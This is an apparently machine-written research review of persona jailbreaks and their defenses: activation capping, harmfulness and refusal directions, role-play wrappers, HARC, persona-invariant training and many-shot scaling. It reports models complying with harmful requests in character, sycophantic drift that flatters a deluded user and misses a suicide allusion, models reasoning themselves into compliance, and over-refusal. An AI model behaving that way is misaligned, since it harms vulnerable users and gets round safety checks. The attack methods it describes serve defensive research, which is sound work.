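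Some of the redirected answers were less reassuring, and they suggest that steering restored the Assistant's manner more reliably than its judgment. When Qwen was given the persona of a human trafficker and asked how to choose targets, the steered model gave advice on recruiting employees, as though it had misunderstood. The steered Gemma, asked about self-harm as a form of protest, still wrote that drastic measures may be necessary, and then urged people in distress to seek help.

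More evidence comes from a model that researchers had fine-tuned to have an evil character. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that successful persona jailbreaks strongly activated the model's direction for evil, while direct harmful requests that failed left its activation near the usual level. The argument predicts this, but comparing successful attacks with failed ones can't separate the effect of the persona from the effect of complying.

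### Correcting only the answers that stray

Ordinary steering adds the same amount to every token, whether or not the model has left its usual character, and this can make the model less capable. Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which changes the activations only when their projection on the Assistant Axis is too low. The rule is

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of one layer's activations h on the Assistant Axis v, and τ is a threshold.

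Suppose that v has length 1 and τ is 2. If the projection is 0.5, then ⟨h, v⟩ − τ is −1.5, so the rule adds 1.5v to the activations and the projection rises to 2. If the projection is 3, the difference is 1, and the rule leaves the activations unchanged because the minimum of 1 and 0 is 0. The rule never changes the part of h perpendicular to v, so a layer keeps most of its information about the subject and the role.

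Despite its name, activation capping sets a lower limit in this case. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) adapts the method to reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. The paper uses clearer terms, with a "floor" that raises low projections to a threshold and a "cap" that lowers high ones. The researchers applied these operations to the tokens of a model's written reasoning, whereas Lu and colleagues studied models without such reasoning.

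To choose the threshold, Lu and colleagues measured projections in 912,000 answers that the models gave as themselves or as other characters. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the 25th gave the best balance between reducing harm and preserving ability. It was also close to the average projection of ordinary Assistant answers, so capping there must raise the projections of many ordinary answers, if only slightly, although Anthropic describes capping as a light-touch method that leaves most behavior alone.

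Capping a single layer did too little. The best settings capped 8 neighboring layers in Qwen (46 to 53 of 64) and 16 in Llama (56 to 71 of 80). These settings cut harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% (roughly 50% in Anthropic's summary). The models did about as well as before on tests of following instructions, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. The team included the emotional intelligence test because they suspected that capping might weaken a model's "soft skills".

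This is a good result for a change that needs no retraining and no information about which subjects are harmful. However, the researchers chose the layers and the threshold by comparing results on the same kinds of jailbreaks and tests, so the method might do somewhat worse on new attacks. They also reported capping results only for Qwen and Llama, although they mapped Gemma too.

The team tracked one persona jailbreak turn by turn. The opening message told Qwen to be an information broker who helps people trade on inside information. Qwen's projection on the axis fell, and it supplied unethical information on request. The projection fell further when the user asked about the broker's background, which required Qwen to invent a life story, and rose when the user asked for explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research. After enough of these explanations, the projection returned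 to the Assistant's normal range. The user then asked how to get a fake passport. Qwen had consistently answered the earlier harmful questions, but it refused this one in half of the runs.

When the researchers replayed the conversation with capping, Qwen was still willing to play the broker, but it refused the harmful requests or suggested ethical alternatives. This is encouraging for the persona view, because the defense removed only the harm and left the user's fiction in place. But a normal reading on the axis was not enough to restore the usual refusal. In the uncapped conversation, Qwen had returned to the Assistant's normal range by the time of the passport question, and it still answered half the time.

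### Drift without an attack

The case for persona defenses is strongest for persona drift, in which a model moves away from the Assistant persona during a conversation, perhaps without anyone trying to cause it.

Lu and colleagues studied drift by having Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 play users who wanted help with code, help with writing, emotional support, or a philosophical discussion about AI. The conversations came in sets of 100, each set on one kind of topic, and each conversation ran for up to 15 turns. The projection stayed in the Assistant's range in coding conversations and mostly stayed there in writing conversations. It fell much lower in the therapy-like and philosophical conversations, in all three target models and with all three simulated users. Gemma also drifted somewhat on writing tasks, probably because users asked for particular creative voices.

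The messages that came before low projections were often innocent. One user described a pottery class where their hands had shaken badly, and another wanted a text to sound rougher and more ironic. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the projection high.

In one of these conversations, a user became convinced that they were awakening Qwen's consciousness. Qwen hedged at first, but the projection fell as the user kept pushing. When the user mentioned that their family was worried, Qwen told the user they were "touching the edges of something real" and later called them a pioneer. In another conversation, Qwen promised an isolated user that it would be with them forever and missed a possible allusion to suicide. When the researchers replayed both conversations with capping, Qwen discussed consciousness in a more measured way in the first and gently encouraged contact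 with other people in the second.

These cases show that capping can prevent harm in conversations where nobody asks for anything forbidden, but not how often such harm occurs, because the users were simulated and the researchers chose conversations of interest.

Another result suggests that the model's position on the axis depends mostly on the latest user message, rather than on a gradual slide away from the Assistant, as the word "drift" implies. The team converted 15,000 user messages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and used these to predict where the model's next answer would fall on the axis. The latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but for only 10% of the variation in the change from the previous answer to the next (R² of 0.10).

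The model's projection depends mainly on the user's latest message and much less on the previous projection. In a therapy-like conversation, the projection may keep falling because the user's messages become more intimate, and each message has about the same effect whatever the projection was before. The researchers add that the earlier conversation still matters indirectly, because it influences what the user writes.

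This finding is partly good news for persona defenses. If the latest message largely sets the persona state, practical questions can bring a model back to its usual character, as they did with the information broker. A simple program that reads only the user's messages could also give some warning of drift, without access to the model's activations. But the finding weakens the idea that another character has taken over. We would expect a character to persist when the subject changes, so a state that follows each new message may be closer to a reaction to the topic. The two are hard to tell apart when users who want a different character also talk about different things.

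Longer tasks may have stronger effects. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 advanced models from 10 organizations in long coding sessions, where a model works as an agent over many steps. Some models drifted substantially, a few almost at once and others after tens of steps, while one barely changed over as many as 1,500 steps. Compaction, which shortens the earlier part of a session to save space, did not reliably reset the persona. These results complicate the earlier finding that coding keeps models in character, which came from conversations of at most 15 turns.

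*ContextEcho* also shows that drift is not limited to small open models. However, it measured behavior rather than projections on the Assistant Axis, and the changes were mostly in the models' tone and how they described themselves. A coding agent that drifts in these ways may still write good code.

### Distance from the Assistant as a measure of danger

If leaving the Assistant persona makes a model dangerous, its distance from that persona should predict harm. Lu and colleagues tested this prediction in the experiments mentioned earlier, in which a harmful request follows a turn of role-play. They combined the 275 roles with 10 unrelated questions to make 2,750 openings, tried 440 harmful questions after each, and calculated how often the answers were harmful.

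The projection in the first turn correlated with the rate of harm in the second at 0.39 to 0.52. Squaring these figures shows that position on the axis accounted for only about 15% to 27% of the variation between openings. Each rate is an average over the same 440 questions, so a few unusual questions don't explain the weak link. Much of the remaining variation seems to come from the role itself. For example, an angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

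Models near the Assistant end of the axis very rarely gave harmful answers in this experiment. An alarm based on the axis would therefore probably miss few dangerous characters, but it would also flag many harmless ones. It could still be useful for choosing which conversations to examine more closely. It would be a poor reason to end a conversation, since so much role-play is legitimate.

The harm that survives capping is a more serious problem for the theory. Between 65.3% and 88.5% of the persona jailbreaks worked on the unprotected models, so cutting that rate by nearly 60% still leaves roughly 26% to 35%. Without a persona, the same questions got harmful answers at most 4.5% of the time. Capping raises the projection to the threshold at every layer where it operates, so the capped models gave harmful answers even though their projections at those layers met the threshold. Models that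 reach the Assistant end of the axis without capping rarely give such answers. This suggests that although a high projection is a sign that the Assistant is answering, forcing the projection up does not fully bring the Assistant back.

One possible reason is that a single direction captures only part of a persona. Lu and colleagues call the assumption of a linear Assistant direction "likely flawed" and say that some of the Assistant's character may be stored in the weights without appearing in the activations. In ordinary chats, all the components of their persona space accounted for only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in activations. There may also be several ways to make a character compliant. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* distinguishes the Assistant Axis from the persona direction that nearly eliminated refusals in Llama. If the two are distinct, an attack could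 move a model along that direction without moving it much along the axis.

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) gives evidence for and against keeping the model in its usual character. The researchers steered a model along one direction while it was playing either an evil character or the Assistant. Under the evil persona, compliance with the most harmful requests rose from 0% to 95%, because steering brought out a character that safety training had been suppressing. Under the Assistant persona, the same steering produced 45% compliance. The researchers conclude that the change in compliance follows from the change in persona. That explains why the evil persona complied more often, but 45% is still high for a model playing the Assistant. The Assistant's answers to open-ended questions also stayed at the bottom of the scale for evil, however strong the steering,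 so a model can apparently become compliant without becoming recognizably evil.

The evidence for capping itself so far comes from two open models, neither of them using written reasoning. Companies with stronger models have the access to repeat the experiments. Lu and colleagues also suggest using the axis to monitor models in real time. Capping offers little protection against deliberate misuse of open models, since anyone who runs the model can leave it out.

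Defenders also have to decide which departures from the Assistant to correct. The capping rule depends only on the projection, so it corrects the angel as strongly as the demon when both are equally far from the Assistant. A defender who wants to leave the angel alone has to measure something other than distance, such as whether the character still refuses harmful requests.

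## The case for making refusal independent of the character

When a user asks for a villain's monologue, a defense that pulls the model back toward the Assistant persona weakens the character the user asked for. Supporters of persona-invariant refusal would let the model play the villain, as long as it still refuses whatever it would refuse as the Assistant.

Proponents of making refusal independent of the character argue that a role should change an answer's tone, vocabulary and opinions, but that it doesn't change whether the content is dangerous. A well-built model could therefore speak in character and still decide whether to help based on the request.

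Whether existing models can refuse independently of the character they play depends on how they produce refusals. If refusing is one of the Assistant's traits, as the persona selection model suggests, then a character that reliably refuses is already partly the Assistant, and this proposal is hard to distinguish from keeping the persona steady. But if a model first detects harm and then refuses in a separate step, role-play could disrupt only the second step, and a defender could repair that step without changing the character.

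### Recognizing harm and refusing it

Chat software adds a few fixed tokens after each user message to mark where the message ends and the answer begins. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, noticed that models refused harmful requests much less often without these tokens. The tokens carry no information about the request, so refusal seems to form, at least in some cases, while the model processes these tokens.

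The researchers compared the model's activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the whole prompt. They used requests without jailbreaks and looked at the model's mistakes, which were harmful requests it had answered and harmless ones it had refused. At the end of the request, the activations for answered harmful requests were closer to those for other harmful requests. At the end of the prompt, they were closer to those for harmless requests that the model had answered. The activations at the end of the request therefore reflected whether a request was harmful, while those at the end of the prompt reflected whether the model would refuse it.

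Subtracting averages at each position gives a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. In Llama 2, the cosine between them was only about 0.1, according to Zhao and colleagues' NeurIPS slides, so the two are nearly at right angles. Adding either direction to a harmless request made models refuse, so this test couldn't show whether the directions represent different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore followed each request with a question about whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" or "No". For a request about baking a cake, the model normally replies "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the reply to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

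A reader of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers' summary on LessWrong, objected that "No" is an answer to this question, so the refusal direction had failed to produce a real refusal. The researchers replied that the direction may work in a shallow way, by prompting words that models have learned to use when refusing. It is still unclear whether models also represent the idea of declining to answer. The main finding still holds, since the two directions did have different effects. The objection matters more for defenses that strengthen the refusal direction, because they might restore the wording of a refusal without any judgment behind it.

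Zhao and colleagues found that the refusal signal was low overall under jailbreaks, while the harmfulness signal remained strong for only some attacks. Earlier evidence pointed the other way. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) reports that successful jailbreaks significantly lowered the harmfulness signal at the end of the instruction in most of the models it covers. The drop was largest for poems and for prompts padded with distracting tasks. Those were not the most successful attacks, however, so hiding the harm from the model can't fully explain why jailbreaks work.

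The two results are compatible if different attacks disrupt different steps. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both signals in Llama 3.1 8B for three kinds of successful attack. DAN, a well-known family of persona prompts, left the harmfulness signal high and suppressed the refusal signal. An attack that rewords the request did the reverse, and one that hides the request in computer code suppressed both. Only the persona attack fits the two-step diagnosis, although a single family of prompts is a small sample.

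A developer could use the surviving signal directly. Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, that classifies a request by the model's own harmfulness signal. On requests that attackers had disguised with persuasive arguments, it was right 75% of the time in Qwen 2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. The signal also survived fine-tuning that taught models to accept harmful instructions. Latent Guard is a content defense that works from inside the model, and it has a familiar limitation, because the harmfulness direction varied more across categories of harm than the refusal direction did.

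### One request, with and without a role

Chowdhury and colleagues, whose wrapper experiment was introduced in the first section, ran the most detailed test of this diagnosis on role-play. They took 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench, two standard safety tests, and wrote a harmless counterpart to each with the same topic, grammatical form and output format. Comparing the harmful and harmless versions removes much of the effect of subject and style, which would otherwise be easy to mistake for harm.

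The four wrappers are set in academic threat analysis, military intelligence, a security exercise and a historical case study. The roles are all professionals with a plausible reason to describe an attack, unlike the demons and traffickers in the persona-drift experiments.

The wrappers nearly eliminated refusal. Depending on the model and the test, the four models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the plain requests and, on average, between 0% and 10.4% of the wrapped ones. Qwen3 14B refused 99.4% of the plain AdvBench requests but none under any wrapper.

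The lower end of the first range is partly due to how refusals were counted. For three of the models, the original count used a program that looks for typical refusal phrases, and by that count Gemma 2 9B refused 52.7% of the plain AdvBench requests. In a later set of Gemma's answers to about half of those requests, a language-model judge classified 98.8% as refusals.

The original comparison also had a confound, because the plain prompts came with a system message describing the model as a helpful assistant and the wrapped prompts did not. Removing that message could have weakened the Assistant persona. But Gemma doesn't accept system messages, so neither of its conditions had one, and its refusals fell as well. The researchers also kept the system message constant in the later experiment, and refusals in three models still fell from 78.0% to 4.4%. The missing message therefore can't account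 for much of the change in behavior.

### Where the signal weakens

To see what happened inside the models, Chowdhury and colleagues averaged the activations for harmful requests and subtracted the average for their harmless counterparts. Call this contrast r for plain prompts and δ for wrapped prompts. They scored how much of the plain contrast survives in the wrapper:

score = ⟨δ, r⟩ / ‖r‖²

A score of 1 means the contrast is as strong along the original direction with the wrapper as without it. The score is 0.25 if the contrast keeps its direction but shrinks to a quarter of its length, and 0 if it keeps its length but turns perpendicular to the original direction.

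The researchers calculated this score twice, once over the tokens of the request and once over the template tokens that introduce the answer. On AdvBench, in the late layers of three models, the score was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but 0.09 to 0.14 at the start of the answer when the wrapper had removed a refusal. When the model refused despite the wrapper, the score at the start of the answer was 0.26 to 0.30. Qwen3 had an even lower score at the start of the answer, 0.067, but no remaining refusals to compare it with. HarmBench and automatically generated role-play prompts showed the same pattern with somewhat higher scores.

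The researchers call this "safety-relay attenuation", meaning that information about harm fails to carry over into the decision. The name goes a little beyond the evidence. Even when a model still refused, the contrast at the start of the answer was about 70% weaker, so a model can refuse despite a large loss. Surviving refusals were also rare under some wrappers. Llama 3.1 8B kept only 4 refusals under the academic wrapper and lost 453. But the gap between lost and surviving refusals persisted when the researchers excluded the smallest groups and used a common reference for all groups.

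The signal at the request stays strong partly because of how these models work. They process text from left to right, so the wrapper's closing instructions, which come after the request, can't affect the activations there. Only text placed before the request, such as the persona, could have weakened the signal at that point. The scores are consistent with a broken link between recognizing harm and refusing, but they don't show that information failed to pass from one position to the other.

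### How much the persona contributes

Comparing the eight versions of each prompt separates the effect of the persona text from the effects of the scenario and the closing instructions. This table gives the results for Llama, Gemma and Qwen 2.5, averaged over both tests and all four wrappers. The remaining answers were neither harmful nor refusals.

| Text around the request | Harmful answers | Refusals |
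|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
| Instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
| Persona and instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scenario and instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

The scenario, instructions and persona each have little effect alone. With Qwen3 included, adding the scenario to the instructions raised the rate of harmful answers by 38.4 percentage points, and adding the instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7 points. Adding the persona to both raised it by only 12.4 points.

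The persona can have a substantial effect. When it was added to the scenario alone, harmful answers rose from 19.3% to 50.5%. When it was added to the other two parts together, about two-thirds of answers were already harmful, which left little room for an increase. The 12.4-point figure is also fragile, because the judge marked about 16% of all its decisions as uncertain. If enough of those cases were decided the other way, the persona's effect could become negative, while the two larger effects would remain positive.

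In Chowdhury and colleagues' experiment, prompts with a scenario and a set of instructions got harmful answers most of the time, even without any text assigning a role. A defense that looks for assigned roles would miss these prompts. One that tracks the persona state, such as activation capping, might do better, since a scenario can imply a character without naming one. Chowdhury and colleagues didn't measure how far the models had moved from the Assistant, so it's unclear whether the prompts worked by changing the character. For persona-invariant refusal to cover these prompts, the decision to refuse has to be independent of the whole fictional frame as well as the role.

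### Repairing the start of the answer

If the weak signal at the start of the answer causes compliance, restoring it should bring refusal back. The researchers tested this by adding the missing contrast, r − δ, to the activations just before the model began to answer a wrapped request. At the best settings, Llama then refused every request that the wrapper had stopped it from refusing. Removing the contrast from plain harmful prompts stopped refusals in up to 96.8% of cases.

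These figures show what the edits can do under favorable conditions. The researchers tested the edits on the same requests they used to calculate them, and the best layer and strength varied by model and wrapper. In Qwen3, the repair raised refusals by 99.2 points under the security-exercise wrapper but by only 0.2 under the military one.

In a related experiment, the team averaged the activations with and without one part of the wrapper, steered the model toward the average without it, and tested the result on separate requests. In prompts without persona text, undoing the scenario this way cut harmful answers by 54.5 points in Llama and 71.7 in Gemma, but by only 13.2 in Qwen3. With persona text in the prompt, the effects were less consistent, and the same kind of edit made almost no difference in Qwen3.

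The edits also made models refuse harmless requests. Steering against the scenario raised refusals of the harmless counterparts by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. Gemma's answers to harmless requests still became more useful. Under the military wrapper, more than 80% of its unedited answers were repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant, and only 9.3% were useful. After the edit it refused essentially everything, but over 40% of its answers were useful because many refusals included sensible alternatives. Even so, an edit that makes a model refuse harmful and harmless requests alike has not reconnected refusal to the recognition of harm. This fits the LessWrong reader's suspicion that some of these directions produce little more than the form of a refusal.

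More precise edits located part of the mechanism in one model, Llama. Three attention heads, small components that move information between tokens, accounted for much of the scenario's effect. Replacing their outputs with those from a prompt without the scenario cut harmful answers by 56.2 points. The researchers then tested whether these heads respond differently to acting out a scenario and analyzing it, but the effects changed with the wording of the instructions. The researchers do not yet know what the heads compute.

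### Models that note the risk and comply

The gap between recognizing harm and refusing can also appear in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Chowdhury and colleagues cite *Knowing-but-Doing* (2026), in which Qin, Lian and colleagues found that models under role-play could comply with harmful requests even when their reasoning acknowledged the safety risk. Qin and colleagues analyze this as moral disengagement, a psychological term for the ways people excuse conduct they know to be wrong.

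Written reasoning did little to protect Qwen3 from the wrappers. The model gave harmful answers to 97.4% of the wrapped AdvBench requests without reasoning and 91.6% with it. On HarmBench, the difference was negligible.

This failure can happen without role-play. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes reasoning models that, after further training on harmless reasoning problems, generate their own justifications for complying with plain harmful requests, so an attacker doesn't have to write one. In one example, a model's reasoning identified a request about stealing credit card information as problematic, then assumed the user wanted it for security purposes. In another, the reasoning treated the question as hypothetical and concluded that legal and ethical concerns didn't apply.

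This shows a weakness in the definition of persona-invariant refusal, which a model can meet while rarely refusing under any persona. Making refusal independent of the persona helps only if the model refuses reliably without one, and a model that jailbreaks itself does not. Strengthening the link between recognizing harm and refusing could help whether or not the model is playing a persona, which is one reason to target that link.

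### Tying recognition to refusal

Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling (HARC) is a fine-tuning method designed for this purpose. Chua and colleagues take the harmfulness direction from the end of the request and the refusal direction from the end of the prompt, as in the earlier work. They add a second pair of directions from the first 32 tokens of the answer because, in their measurements, both signals returned strongly while the model was writing a harmful answer to a persona attack. By then the model had already begun to comply, and the signals came too late to stop it.

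During training, p_harm and p_ref measure how closely the model's activations point along the two directions. The method minimizes these losses:

L_harmful = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

L_harmless = max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref)

The loss is positive for a harmful request until both measures reach a target m, and for a harmless request whenever either measure is above zero. The same losses apply to the second pair of directions. Two further terms keep the model's answers to harmless requests close to the original ones and train it to explicitly refuse harmful requests.

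These formulas score each signal separately and don't compare the two. The link between them forms indirectly, as training repeatedly raises both on harmful text and lowers both on harmless text. Because the model changes during training, the method recalculates the directions every 200 steps. After training, the two directions were much closer together in the targeted layers, and persona attacks now activated both, as plain harmful requests do.

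Chua and colleagues tested the result against four attacks: rewording, persuasion, nested fiction and hiding the request in code. They compared it with several other defenses, including circuit breakers, RepBend (which bends a model's activations along safety directions), and fine-tuning on either sample answers (imitation training) or pairs of better and worse answers (preference training). The table gives the average attack success rate and the share of questions refused on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that look harmful.

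| Version of the model | Llama: attack success | Llama: harmless refused | Qwen: attack success | Qwen: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.0% | 10.9% | 63.2% | 9.1% |
| Imitation training | 15.7% | 23.9% | 25.7% | 33.9% |
| Preference training | 6.7% | 48.8% | 32.4% | 16.5% |
| Circuit breakers | 12.0% | 11.3% | 50.9% | 5.7% |
| RepBend | 7.8% | 87.8% | 1.9% | 100% |
| HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 13.3% | 2.6% |
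| HARC with preference training | 1.5% | 10.0% | 26.0% | 5.7% |

HARC's advantage is that it reduced both successful attacks and over-refusal, whereas RepBend stopped more attacks by refusing almost everything. The comparison with imitation training is the most informative because both methods used the same training texts. HARC's added losses cut attack success further and reduced refusals of harmless questions from 23.9% to 3.5% in Llama. Average scores on ability tests stayed about the same. Adding preference training helped Llama but doubled the attack success rate in Qwen, so we shouldn't assume that combining defenses improves protection.

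Nested fiction, in which the attacker places the request inside a story within a story, is the closest of the four attacks to role-play. HARC cut its success rate from 24.5% to 1.0% in Llama and from 63.7% to 1.0% in Qwen. The attack that hides the request in code still succeeded 29.0% of the time in Llama and 34.0% in Qwen. This is consistent with how HARC works, since it strengthens an existing harmfulness signal and the code attack leaves little signal to strengthen. Persona attacks usually leave the request in plain words, so they are a favorable case for HARC.

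The method also worked on models with 70 billion parameters or more. In Llama 3.1 70B, the three attacks other than code each succeeded less than 1% of the time. But the researchers didn't test the method against attackers who know about it and design prompts to get around it. Someone with access to the weights could undo the protection by fine-tuning the model on about 160 harmful examples. The researchers think the method is easy to undo and preserves abilities so well because it changes only a narrow part of the model's activity.

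### Training the answer to ignore the persona

A developer can also train for the desired behavior directly, without finding any directions. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Intent from Role*, start from what they call the structural separation hypothesis. It holds that an ideally aligned model satisfies

π(safe answer | p, q) ≈ π(safe answer | q)

for every persona p and every harmful request q, where π is the probability the model assigns. The persona may change the style and organization of an answer, but not the chance that the answer is safe.

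Their method, Persona-Invariant Alignment, works in rounds. An automated search rewrites and combines persona descriptions, keeping the ones that get the most harmful answers, and the model then trains against them. The central part of the training is a consistency loss:

L = KL( π(· | q) ‖ π(· | p, q) )

KL divergence measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and it is zero when they match. Here the first set is the model's distribution of answers to the bare request, and the second is its distribution under the persona. The loss trains the model to refuse as every character the way it usually does. It treats the answer without a persona as fixed, because otherwise training could reduce the divergence by making the ordinary answers less safe.

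Li and colleagues derive the loss from a measure of how much the persona reveals about the answer. They prove that this measure can't exceed the average KL divergence between the distribution of answers under each persona and a fixed distribution that ignores personas. In practice, they train with the two distributions in the reverse order to stop the model from collapsing onto a single stock reply, so the proof motivates the loss but doesn't guarantee that it works.

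The full training also includes preference pairs, half of them with personas, and 15,000 ordinary examples that preserve the model's general abilities. Another model rewrote the answers in a third of these ordinary examples in random personas. Without these rewritten answers, the model might learn that any persona is a sign of harm.

They tested the trained models on personas that were not in the training set. These personas were built from personality types and refined against a different model. Each figure is the average attack success rate over seven sets of harmful requests.

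| Defense | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1% | 30.2% |
| Preference training | 44.7% | 15.2% |
| Self-RedTeam (training against its own attacks) | 34.0% | 20.7% |
| SmoothLLM (randomly altered copies of the prompt) | 33.6% | 24.0% |
| The model checks its own answer | 21.7% | 8.0% |
| Imitation training | 12.2% | 7.5% |
| Full method without the consistency loss | 9.9% | 7.2% |
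| Full method | 5.4% | 5.2% |

With no persona, the original models gave harmful answers to the same seven sets of requests 6.7% and 4.6% of the time on average. The trained models were therefore about as safe under unfamiliar personas as the original models were with no persona, which is close to what the hypothesis predicts.

Most of the improvement, however, came from training the models on many examples of personas that refuse. This reduced attack success to 9.9% in Qwen and 7.2% in Llama without the consistency loss. Adding the loss nearly halved the remaining rate in Qwen and cut it by over a quarter in Llama. These gains are useful, but the results give only modest support to the idea that consistency between personas is the main reason the defense works.

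The side effects were moderate. Qwen refused 9.1% of harmless requests, up from 5.4% but far below the 19.7% that followed imitation training. Llama's rate rose from 12.8% to 17.9%, the highest of the four versions compared. Scores barely changed on CharacterEval, a Chinese test of role-playing. The average for character consistency went from 2.83 to 2.82 in Qwen and from 2.69 to 2.63 in Llama. These scores are the best evidence that developers can make refusal more reliable without spoiling the characters for people who use role-play harmlessly.

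It is less clear whether the training separated refusal from the persona inside the model. The consistency loss matches the whole answer, including its style, to the one the model would give without a persona. A model could satisfy it by dropping the character whenever a harmful request arrives and answering as the Assistant. That would be a good defense, but it would work by keeping the Assistant persona stable during harmful requests, rather than by getting the model to refuse while still playing, for example, a villain. Measuring the trained model's position on the Assistant Axis during refusals would help distinguish these possibilities.

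The tests were also simpler than many real attacks, since each prompt gave only a short persona description followed by the request. In the wrapper experiment, the scenario and closing instructions together did more damage than the persona alone, and the consistency loss covered neither of them. On the set containing ready-made jailbreak prompts, the trained models still gave harmful answers 17.6% and 13.3% of the time.

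Comparing these results with those from other papers is risky because the graders score so differently. Li and colleagues report that Qwen 2.5 7B gave harmful answers to 2.8% of plain HarmBench requests, while Chowdhury and colleagues report 35.4% on a sample of 200. If the higher figure is more accurate, the model's answer without a persona is a much worse training target than the method assumes.

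### Requests that a role makes harmful

The hypothesis applies to requests that are harmful whoever answers them, such as R. It gives less guidance on requests that are harmful only because of the persona, such as the tax evader's question about overhead costs. That question is harmless without the persona, so a model that refused it equally often under every persona would always answer it. The definition doesn't specify whether the answer should explain how to evade taxes.

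Training for consistency could handle this case, because the answer without a persona is ordinary business advice. But applying it to every innocent question would remove the character from all its answers, which supporters of this view want to avoid. So a developer has to decide for which requests the persona may shape the substance of the answer. That decision requires the same judgments about harmful and harmless subjects as writing a content filter's list.

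## What a long run of examples changes in the model

A many-shot prompt gives the model a long run of examples without assigning it a role or setting a scene. A model that answers R at the end of one may have inferred from the examples that it is playing an assistant who helps with anything. Or it may have continued the pattern of answering every question in full, with no change of character.

Whether the examples make the model adopt a character or only set a pattern for it to copy affects which defenses can work. If the model adopts a character, a defender could stop the attack by keeping the persona stable. If it only copies a pattern, the persona state may look normal while the model complies, and the defender has to make the model less likely to copy such patterns.

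### How the attack grows with the number of examples

In 2024, Cem Anil and colleagues at Anthropic measured how the attack's success depends on the number of examples. They had a model without harmlessness training write hundreds of compliant answers, shuffled them, and put the target request at the end. On Claude 2.0, five examples had no effect and 256 worked consistently. On yes/no questions about traits such as psychopathy, about 128 examples were enough to make all five models tested, from four companies, give the malign answers.

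The team also recorded the probability a model assigned to a particular harmful answer, which can rise long before the model gives such an answer. For n examples, they found

−E[log P(harmful answer)] = C·n^(−α) + K

The left side is the average negative log-probability of the harmful answer, which falls as the answer becomes more likely. C sets how high it starts, α sets how fast it falls, and K is the level it approaches. A power law of this form also described how models improve at harmless tasks, such as trivia and common-sense questions, when a prompt contains more examples. Anil and colleagues took this as some evidence that the attack uses the ordinary mechanism for learning from a prompt. If so, developers may find it hard to remove the weakness without damaging a useful ability.

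Ordinary safety training raised C but left α unchanged. If α is 0.5 and K is 0, doubling C means that an attacker needs four times as many examples to reach the same probability. Training on many-shot attacks of up to ten examples, with a harmless answer at the end, had much the same effect. Anthropic wrote at the time that such training "merely delayed the jailbreak". Larger models tended to have a larger α, so they needed fewer examples.

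One experiment bears on whether the examples give the model a character, but doesn't settle it. The researchers asked for help with deception after examples on other subjects. The attack failed when all the examples concerned discrimination, but when they covered every harmful category except deception, it worked about as well as with examples of deception. A character could explain this, since a bigot isn't necessarily a con artist, while someone who helps with violence, drugs and hate speech would probably help with fraud too. But it's equally well explained if the model learned a pattern, which would be to answer questions about discrimination after the narrow set of examples and to answer any question after the broad set.

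### Examples as evidence

Later work tried to explain the shape of the curve with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief in light of evidence. On this account, the model starts with an estimate of how likely each behavior is to come next, called the prior, and each example shifts that estimate.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, used this idea to ask whether safety training makes a model forget how a harmful assistant behaves or only lowers the prior for that behavior. The chat version of Llama 3.1 8B started with a lower prior for unsafe behavior than the base version, but with enough examples its estimate still rose to the maximum. They concluded that training had reduced the prior and left the model just as able to learn the behavior from a prompt. This would explain why Anil and colleagues found that training changed C but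 not α.

The evidence for a Bayesian mechanism is weaker than the evidence for that pattern. On seven chat models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, curves with no Bayesian basis fitted about as well as the Bayesian curve, and Arora and colleagues say they have not proved that language models are Bayesian learners. Their Bayesian curve did do better in small models trained on artificial data. When fitted to the first 5% of the points, it predicted the rest with an error of 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the power law.

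In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) gave the Bayesian account a harder test by changing the number of examples and steering the model at the same time. They used five personas that chat models don't normally adopt, representing psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each persona has 1,000 statements, and the model answers whether it would say each one. The persona's answer is "Yes" for half and "No" for the other half, so a model can't match it by repeating one word.

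The prompts contained up to 128 questions with the persona's answers, followed by a new question. To steer the model, the researchers found a direction for each persona by subtracting averages in the usual way, then added it at the layer where it worked best. They tested 25 prompt lengths and 33 steering strengths, with 100 random sequences of examples for each combination, and recorded the probability of the persona's answer.

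The account predicts this probability in two steps:

log o = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

p = σ(log o)

Here o is the odds in favor of the persona, N is the number of examples, and m is the steering strength (written α in the general formula for steering). The function σ gives 50% for log odds of 0, about 12% for −2, and about 88% for 2.

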